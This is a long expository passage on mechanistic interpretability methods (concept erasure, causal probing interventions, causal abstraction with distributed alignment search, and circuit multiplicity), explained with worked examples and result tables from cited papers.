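In this example, the tilt makes the probe more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can tilt even when A's own coordinates predict A perfectly. Their theorem assumes that the activations are fixed, that A and B have separate coordinates, and that training maximises the margin, the distance from the probe's decision boundary to the nearest input. Logistic regression approaches this maximum-margin solution after enough training if some linear probe fits the data perfectly.

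The condition concerns only the inputs nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses A's coordinates alone. If B's coordinates also separate these inputs correctly by A's label, the best probe overall gives some weight to B. When A has a single coordinate, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

Suppose that A's coordinate is 1 or −1 on hard inputs and 3 or −3 on easy ones. B's coordinate is always 1 or −1, with the same sign as A's on hard inputs and the opposite sign on easy ones. A probe that uses only A has a margin of 1. A probe with equal weights on both coordinates has a margin of 1.41, because (1 + 1)/√2 and (3 − 1)/√2 are both 1.41. If half of the inputs are hard, the labels for A and B are uncorrelated, but the probe with the largest margin still tilts 45 degrees toward B. Balancing the labels therefore does not always prevent the tilt.

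### Detecting and removing an absent concept

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on networks that did not use the concept. For example, they trained a language model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "no" and "never". They then trained probes for negation on data in which the "negation" and "contradiction" labels agreed on a chosen share κ of the examples. In our notation, κ is 1 − d. Here, κ = 0.5 means no correlation, and κ = 1 means the labels are aliased.

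At κ = 0.5, the probe for negation was right about half the time, which correctly suggests that the concept was absent. Its accuracy rose with κ, as we would expect from a probe that detects contradiction, because such a probe gets a share κ of the negation labels right without any information about negation. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial sentences. In a network that did represent the concept, the probe's accuracy was about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and also rose with the correlation.

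They then used nullspace projection to remove the unused concepts from four networks. All four became less accurate, although none should have. Chance accuracy is 50% in each case.

| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove | Task accuracy after repeated removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | Does it contain number words? | Sentence length | 50% at every κ |
| Sentence pairs | Is there a contradiction? | Negation words | Chance at every κ tested above 0.5 |
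| Tweets | Does it mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% at every κ tested above 0.5 |
| Tweets | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% at every κ tested above 0.5 |

On the artificial sentences, many rounds of removal could destroy the network's ability to do a task even when the labels were uncorrelated, though higher correlation made the damage happen faster. Retraining the network's last layer after each round reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8.

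Stopping the removal early can leave the network more dependent on the concept than it was before. On the artificial sentences with κ = 0.8, the network's accuracy began to fall at about the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the network's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The projection had mixed length into the coordinates that the network used for number words.

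A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these networks used the removed concepts. Removing random directions is not a sufficient control, because it is unlikely to damage the task's features as much as removing a tilted probe's direction does.

Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains the network so that a probe for the concept fails. On the sentence pairs, the probe's accuracy fell only to about κ, because features for contradiction predict negation that well. The accuracy would be the same whether or not information about negation remained. They recommend first testing a removal method on a network known not to use the concept, where removal should not change the network's answers.

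### Erasing A separately with and without B

LEACE removes far fewer directions than nullspace projection, but it has the same problem with correlated labels. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it doesn't even hide A completely. Among inputs with B, the second coordinate is 0.2 when A is present and 1.8 when A is absent, so anyone who knows B can still recover A.

He and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If A and B are correlated and the erased activations still carry a linear signal for B, then A must be linearly detectable in the whole dataset, among inputs with the same value of B, or both. The proof also applies to another method, SPLINCE, even though SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and B.

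Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes A's linear signal separately among inputs with B and inputs without B. In our example, this leaves activations that depend only on B. One can still guess A from B, but only as well as the correlation between their labels allows. If the network then does worse, this suggests that it used information about A beyond what B provides. This is a more useful test when B is the rival explanation.

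He and colleagues developed TC-LEACE to protect patients' privacy. In one experiment, the task was to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear probes had lost to LEACE, and hid the tubes within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. It needs labels for both concepts and examples of all four combinations, so it cannot separate aliases or protect a correlated concept that nobody has listed.

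### Erasing or swapping

A researcher can change a concept's value, for example from singular to plural, instead of erasing the concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on BERT. The model had to choose a verb for sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the correct form depends on "boy". The researchers intervened on the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and checked whether this also changed the number of the nearer noun, "keys".

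They measured the effects with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. Each probe gives a probability for singular and for plural. Let p be the probability of plural for "boy" after the intervention.

- **Completeness** measures how fully the intervention changed the target. For a swap to plural, it is p. For an erasure, it is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is 1 when the probe finds both values equally likely.
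- **Selectivity** measures how little the other property changed. It is 1 minus the change in the probability for "keys", divided by the largest change possible.

They combined the two into a reliability score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table gives each method's results in BERT's last layer at the strength that maximised its reliability.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
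|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Nullspace projection | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

With every method, a strong enough intervention on "boy" also affected "keys". The nonlinear swaps were most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

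AlterRep uses the same probes as nullspace projection but moves each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that it works better because "boy" can become "boys", whereas no English noun lacks number. Activations with number erased may therefore be unlike any that the network produces. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so the low completeness of erasure may be partly due to errors in those probes.

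Swapping does not solve the problem of correlated labels. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE, and describes a related swap that reverses the covariance between the activations and the concept. In our example with a correlation of 0.8, the smallest such linear change turns B's coordinate into B − 1.6A. This reverses the sign of B's coordinate on the 90% of inputs where A and B agree, so a network that used only B would change its answer on those inputs after a swap of A.

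*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied similar measures to newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its own swapping method, HDMI, was generally at least as reliable as AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on grammatical tests, though FGSM was more selective on one of them. These scores measure selectivity only for the properties the researchers chose to check.

### What a change in the output supports

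A researcher might erase the concept "pet" from the activations of a network that identifies household photographs and find that the network becomes less accurate. The researcher can attribute the drop in accuracy to the missing pet information only with evidence that information about rooms is still there. Validation probes can provide that evidence, but only if their training data include pets outdoors and rooms without pets.

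The same pictures allow a more direct test. Changing "pet" to "no pet" in the activations for a dog on a beach, without changing anything else, should change the output if the network uses pets and have no effect if it uses only rooms.

If removing a concept does not change the output, the network may still use the concept. Linear erasure can leave nonlinearly encoded information behind, and later layers can recover what an earlier layer lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The network may also have used the concept before the layer where the researcher removed it.

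Even a complete and selective intervention shows only that the network uses the concept at that layer, for that task and on those inputs. It doesn't show what the network computes from the concept. If A and B are aliased in the data used to fit the intervention, fitting it to A's labels changes the activations in exactly the same way as fitting it to B's, so the effect on the output isn't evidence for one name over the other.

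## Testing whole algorithms with causal abstraction

Changing a concept inside a network can show that the network uses it, but not what the network computes from it. To find that out, researchers write down a complete algorithm for the task, assign each intermediate result to a part of the network, and check whether changing that part alters the output as the algorithm predicts. An algorithm predicts the effect of every such change, so it is less likely than a single label to fit by accident. Several algorithms can still fit equally well, sometimes because the data lack inputs that would distinguish them and sometimes because the test is too easy to pass.

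### Swapping half of a comparison

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a task that compares two pairs of shapes. Each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, Y₁ for whether the first pair matches and Y₂ for whether the second does, and outputs True if they are equal.

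Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to solve the task. In its first hidden layer, four neurons hold the difference between the first two shapes, and four others hold the difference between the last two. An alignment assigns the first four neurons to Y₁ and the other four to Y₂, and translates their activations into True or False. The neurons in the next layer don't correspond to any variable, so the alignment leaves them out.

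The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network by setting some neurons, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the intervention into the algorithm's terms and run the algorithm with it.

Most settings of the neurons never occur on any input, so researchers usually copy activations from a real one. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a source input and record the activations assigned to a variable. They then run it on a base input with those activations in place of its own. Here is one such swap of Y₁:

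| | Shapes | Y₁ | Y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, triangle, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with the source's Y₁ | | False | False | True |

The network outputs False for each input on its own, so the algorithm's prediction that combining them gives True is risky. The hand-built network does output True for the combination.

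Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable, and the hand-built network has an IIA of 1 across all of them. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, so IIA is the algorithm's accuracy at predicting the network's ordinary output.

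### Finding a rotated variable

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network outputs 1 if its inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

- y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output layer undoes the rotation, adds the two results and outputs 1 if the sum is 2.

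Neither neuron stores x₁. If an algorithm stores x₁, swapping its value from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) should give (1, 1) and so an output of 1. Swapping the neuron y₁ gives activations (0.94, 0.94), for which the sum is only 1.77, and the output is 0. But if we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the activations are exactly those for (1, 1), and the output is 1.

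Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the rotated alignment has an IIA of 1. The wrong alignment, which uses the neuron y₁ alone, still has an IIA of 13/16 (0.81), because the algorithm and the network both give 0 on most swaps. An IIA of 0.81 can therefore be poor if many of the swaps are easy.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher chooses an algorithm and the number of coordinates that will hold its variable. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent then adjusts the rotation until swapping those coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that DAS can find the shape-comparison algorithm in a network trained on the task, although the algorithm is not apparent from the trained weights.

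### Swaps on which two algorithms disagree

DAS learns only from the swaps in its training data, and two algorithms can fit those swaps equally well. Suppose a network outputs 1 for photographs of pets indoors and 0 for all others, and we want to know what one direction in its activations stores. The direction stores whether there is a pet in the pet algorithm, and whether the scene is indoors in the room algorithm. In both, the network gets the other piece of information from elsewhere.

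Both algorithms give the right output for every photograph, even a dog on a beach or an empty kitchen, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart. They differ only in what they predict after a swap. The pet algorithm combines the source's pet with the base's setting, while the room algorithm combines the source's setting with the base's pet. Each cell of the table gives the pet algorithm's prediction and then the room algorithm's, in bold where they differ.

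| Base | Source: no pet, outdoors | Source: pet outdoors | Source: empty room | Source: pet indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pet, outdoors | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pet outdoors | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **0, 1** | **0, 1** |
| Empty room | 0, 0 | **1, 0** | 0, 0 | **1, 0** |
| Pet indoors | 0, 0 | **1, 0** | **0, 1** | 1, 1 |

The two algorithms make different predictions for six of the 16 kinds of swap, and all six involve a discordant photograph. If pets and rooms always coincide in the data, only the four corner cells are available. The predictions agree in all four, so the algorithms have the same IIA whatever the network does.

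We can still use the corner cells to rule out other algorithms. For example, if the direction stored the finished answer, putting the activations from an indoor scene with a pet into an empty outdoor scene would give 1, whereas both of our algorithms predict 0.

Let D be the share of swaps on which two algorithms make different predictions. If we test both algorithms with the same swapped activations, their IIAs can differ by at most D, because on every other swap the network's output matches both predictions or neither. Let q be the share of the swaps with different predictions on which the network's output matches the pet algorithm's prediction. If there are only two possible outputs, the pet algorithm's IIA minus the other's is D(2q − 1). This is the same formula as for discordant inputs, with swaps in place of inputs.

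In natural data D can be very small. Suppose 1% of the photographs are discordant, split equally between the two discordant kinds, and the rest are split equally between pets indoors and outdoor scenes without pets. If we pair photographs at random, D is about 0.01. IIAs of 0.97 and 0.96 would then look like a tie, even though the network might have followed the pet algorithm on every swap where the two algorithms give different outputs. With equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, D is 0.375.

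The definition of IIA does not require researchers to include these swaps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Researchers can therefore deliberately choose the pairs in the bold cells and report the result for each cell, as in a factorial design.

The bound on the gap does not apply when researchers train a separate rotation for each algorithm, as they usually do, because the swapped activations then differ too. If the training photographs are aliased, the two searches use identical training examples, and any difference between their results comes from the random starting point. If the photographs are varied, both algorithms may do well, each with its own direction. These results don't conflict, since the network could store pets in one direction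 and rooms in another. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied DAS to the language model Alpaca, accordingly treats an algorithm as a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment.

### Moving Paris to Asia

If a direction stores a city's continent, swapping it should change the continent but not the city's language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this requirement into a benchmark. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

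The language model Llama2-7B completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". If we replace the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo, the model should answer "Asia". If we make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". Huang and colleagues compute three scores:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps in which the target attribute takes the source's value.
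- **Iso** is the share in which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- **Disentangle** is the average of Cause and Iso.

An intervention that did nothing would get a Disentangle score of about 50% on questions the model answers correctly, because Iso would be 1 and Cause about 0. The scores below are therefore less impressive than they look. The test used either entities or prompt wordings absent from training.

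| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Selected neurons, trained on Cause and Iso | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, trained on Cause and Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |

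Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so its training doesn't penalize changes to the other attributes. For instance, swapping its continent feature also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Huang and colleagues' new version, multi-task DAS, adds training examples in which the other attributes must stay the same. These examples work like the bold cells in the table of pets and rooms, because a feature that mixes continent with time zone fails on them.

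Unlike the pet network, which has only one output, RAVEL can test one attribute at a time by changing the prompt. It could therefore separate even two attributes that coincide for every city, as long as the model stores them in different places.

Even multi-task DAS could not isolate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and all five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. Correlation may explain the first pair, since a city's country usually determines its language, but it is a less likely explanation for the second, since latitude and longitude are only weakly related across cities. They do, however, share a set of possible answers, because both are numbers. The model may store both coordinates in one subspace, and it may work out a city's language from its country, in which case changing the country ought to change the language. Huang and colleagues accept that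 some attributes may be inseparable in the model, so a low Iso score doesn't always mean that the method has failed.

Iso also depends on the layer tested. For the country feature, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so two attributes can appear entangled at one layer but separate at a later one.

Side effects also appeared with every method in the later tests of Canby and colleagues on BERT.

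### Eighty-five circuits for one XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether complete data leaves only one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs, so no combinations are missing from the data.

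They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task on their own. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible way and ran what was left. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

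For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes "or" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but "and" if we set the threshold at 1.5. The network passes the activation itself to the next layer without applying a threshold, so we cannot determine which threshold is right by testing the four input combinations.

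Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its variables. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They calculated IIA from every pair of inputs, so testing more swaps could not distinguish between them.

These counts exaggerate the number of different explanations. In another of their XOR networks, 4 of the 56 formulas they tried had perfect alignments. Two of those four, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", use the same two neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1. Other ties in that network are less trivial. For the first formula, either of two neurons could hold "A or B".

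As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labelings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit labeling. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. Large language models are much wider than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how ambiguous they are. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

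### Dormant directions

A swap can also produce the right output by a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The third neuron copies x to the output. The first also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. If we swap along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, from the source x = 5 into the base x = 1, the hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third neuron. The swap uses the variation in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one.

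The first and third neurons have the same activation on every input, so this is the correlation problem again, with two neurons in place of two concepts. An intervention can solve it here, because setting the first neuron by itself never changes the output, while setting the third does.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and it relies partly on the position of the repeated name to do so. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward neurons in layer 8 contribute little to this, but DAS found a direction among them that seemed to hold the position. The table compares this direction with one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The middle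 column gives the average drop in the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, after a swap from a sentence with the names in the opposite order.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
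| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the layer had a large effect, but swapping the whole layer did not. Most of the effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. They conclude that the direction in the layer is an illusion and that the residual stream direction is real.

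Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a direction that changes 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, has failed the test. In their own study of Alpaca, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their use of log-odds, arguing that several components often share a task and that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

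Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees is a good explanation. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the neuron appears to fail. But it fails only because the vector is left at its reduced length of 0.45. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 and the neuron passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the network has a single output and removing the disconnected part makes the two directions identical. The test is therefore no use in this small network, though not for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

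In GPT-2 the test distinguished the two directions, and if the layer normally carries the information, it is hard to explain why swapping one direction has a different effect from swapping the whole layer. Wu and colleagues are right that anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected the direction in the layer anyway. But in the copying network the wrong direction has a perfect IIA, so a high IIA doesn't rule out a dormant route.

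### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

DAS allows only rotations as alignment maps, but causal abstraction itself allows any reversible function of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test is uninformative without a restriction on the map, because any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it.

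Roughly, the map can give every input its own code, because no two inputs produce the same activations. A swap combines the codes of two inputs, and the map can send each new combination to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the outputs.

Such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on the task with two names, using the Pythia language models. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. IIA was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When the maps were restricted to rotations, the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect IIA only once it was fully trained, and its IIA rose roughly as it learned the task.

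The IIA of rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can also learn part of the task. According to Sutter and colleagues, earlier work on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, also found some above-chance results on random models.

In a more demanding test, where the training and test sentences used different names, the nonlinear maps had low IIA on the test sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map trained on some inputs will work on others.

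Another possible defense of the restriction to rotations is that networks really do store variables in linear subspaces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known examples of variables with nonlinear representations in pretrained large language models, although small recurrent networks do have them. This is a reasonable basis for preferring rotations in language models, but a method that searches only for linear representations is unlikely to find any exceptions.

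### Better data or a stricter test

If two explanations have the same IIA but predict different outputs for some untested swap, the problem is limited data, and running that swap can distinguish them. If they agree on every possible swap, or if each has its own map that can be trained to fit any result, IIA as a criterion can't distinguish them, however many swaps are run.

| Source of the tie | Would new inputs help? | Remedy |
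|---|---|---|
| Pets and rooms coincide in the photographs | Yes | Add pets outdoors and empty rooms, and run the discriminating swaps |
| Several labelings fit all four XOR inputs | No | Require more of an explanation than a perfect IIA |
| A swap works through a dormant route | No | Test the parts of the direction separately, and compare with a swap of the whole layer |
| A flexible map fits any algorithm | Only if the map never trained on them | Restrict the map, test it on new names, and repeat the search on a random network |

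For the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to include evidence that the parts of the network it leaves out don't matter. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because in their experiments this criterion did not narrow the candidates to one.

Another option is to use activations as evidence, as well as outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. From each algorithm they made 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. They measured whether the activations of two networks were as similar as those of networks known to share an algorithm, on a scale where 1 means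 indistinguishable. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The method can separate networks that give nearly the same answers, but someone still has to interpret one network in each group.

We need both to restrict the map and to add data that separates the concepts. If we train a separate unrestricted map for each algorithm, the pet and room algorithms can both reach a perfect IIA on all 16 kinds of swap, so adding examples of dogs on beaches doesn't help us tell them apart. Allowing only rotations doesn't help either if every pet in the data is indoors, because the training examples are then the same for both algorithms and the search returns the same direction for each.

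## When two explanations are real rivals

A long list of fitting explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands for one small XOR network, but some explanations in such lists differ only in notation. Before collecting pictures of dogs on beaches to test two explanations, a researcher should ask whether the two could ever make different predictions.

### Wordings, levels and rivals

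Sometimes two explanations are the same claim in different words. "The unit detects polygons with three sides" and "the unit detects polygons with three corners" agree on every possible input, because every polygon with three sides has three corners, so no test can distinguish them. Apparent synonyms don't always meet this standard. "Dog" and "canine" may apply to exactly the same images in a photo collection, but a wolf is a canine and not a dog.

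Two explanations can also describe one process at different levels of detail. If a network checks whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, "it detects permutations" and "it sorts the list and compares the result with 1 to 10" can both be true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no level is uniquely mechanistic, and questions the common assumption that every network has a single natural decomposition. Méloux and colleagues accordingly count two explanations as conflicting only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network.

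"Pet" and "fur" are rival explanations of a unit, though a researcher who can't choose between them might treat them as two levels of one explanation and say that the unit detects pets by their fur. A fur coat has fur but is not a pet, and a hairless cat is a pet without fur, so the two explanations predict different activations on these inputs. If the unit is active on the coat and inactive on the cat, then "pet" is the wrong name, even if fur usually indicates a pet.

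Two explanations are real rivals if they predict different results for some possible test. For example, "pet" and "indoors" make different predictions for a dog on a beach. New data can settle only this kind of disagreement. The test may have to be an intervention rather than a new input, as in a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The three candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, and both together.

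| Test | Network's output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "Both" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B switched off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

X has only two possible values, and all three circuits give the right output for both, so no input can distinguish them. Switching off one neuron at a time rules out every circuit except "both".

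Some pairs of explanations are harder to classify. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which Méloux and colleagues describe as positing different underlying entities but making identical predictions. People can disagree about whether these are two theories or two wordings of the same theory, and no experiment will settle it. Some explanations of networks may form similar pairs.

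### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva define precisely when two explanations are the same. In their terms, an interpretation is an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations are the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

Whether two explanations are rivals depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. At the coarsest level, an interpretation is a single step from input to output, so all networks with the same outputs share it. At the finest level, the interpretation is the network itself, so only an exact copy shares it. At a level in between, "sort ascending, then compare" and "sort descending, then compare" are the same if we care only that the network sorts, but different if we care which number comes first.

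Since nobody can list every implementation, Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples:

1. For each of two networks, they change parts that don't matter for the task. The resulting variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. They take two variants of one network and one variant of the other, and check which pair has more similar activations. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error.
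3. They repeat this many times, with each network in turn supplying the two variants.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its sibling than to the other network's variant about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the sibling is always closer, the score is 0. A low score is less conclusive than a high one, because siblings may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

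This method separated the hand-written sorting and counting algorithms well. Sun and Toneva also tried it on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using sentences about two people such as Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva infer that researchers could learn how the largest Pythia model they tested does this task by studying a much smaller one.

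However, networks in this comparison have the same circuit exactly when they belong to the same family, so we can't separate the effects of the two. The two families also differ in training data and architecture, either of which could make activations less similar. The hand-written networks are better evidence, because Sun and Toneva varied the architecture while keeping the algorithm fixed.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

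Researchers often take a difference between two circuits as evidence of two mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target.

They used five kinds of prompt. Four kinds each took their words from a single frequency band, from rare to very common in the models' training text. The fifth mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a program that deletes a connection between two components if doing so barely changes the output. They ran it three times for each kind of prompt on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

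The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently larger. In every model, circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands, although the difference was small. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections if they came from the same band and 36.6% if they did not.

One explanation is that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism. If so, the connections that ACDC selected only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five kinds of prompt, then added those selected for only one kind. The added connections raised accuracy on the other kinds of prompt 81% to 97% as much as on the kind they were selected for. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections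 selected for at least three of the five kinds recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

Interchange interventions led to the same conclusion. In those four models, swapping activations between prompts from different bands made the output follow the source prompt at least 94% of the time. The rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, the connections specific to one band transferred 94% to 99% of their benefit.

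These results would mean little if the tests could not detect separate mechanisms. To check that they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to follow two rules. The first token in the prompt determined whether the network should copy the token that had followed the query earlier, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, switching off the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and switching off the feed-forward neurons did the reverse.

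They ran the circuit tests on these six networks. Circuits extracted for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between repetitions. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and on average slightly reduced accuracy. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different components. These networks are an easier case than a large pretrained model, where two mechanisms might share most of their components. In the copying experiment, the transfer test could reliably detect only own-band advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

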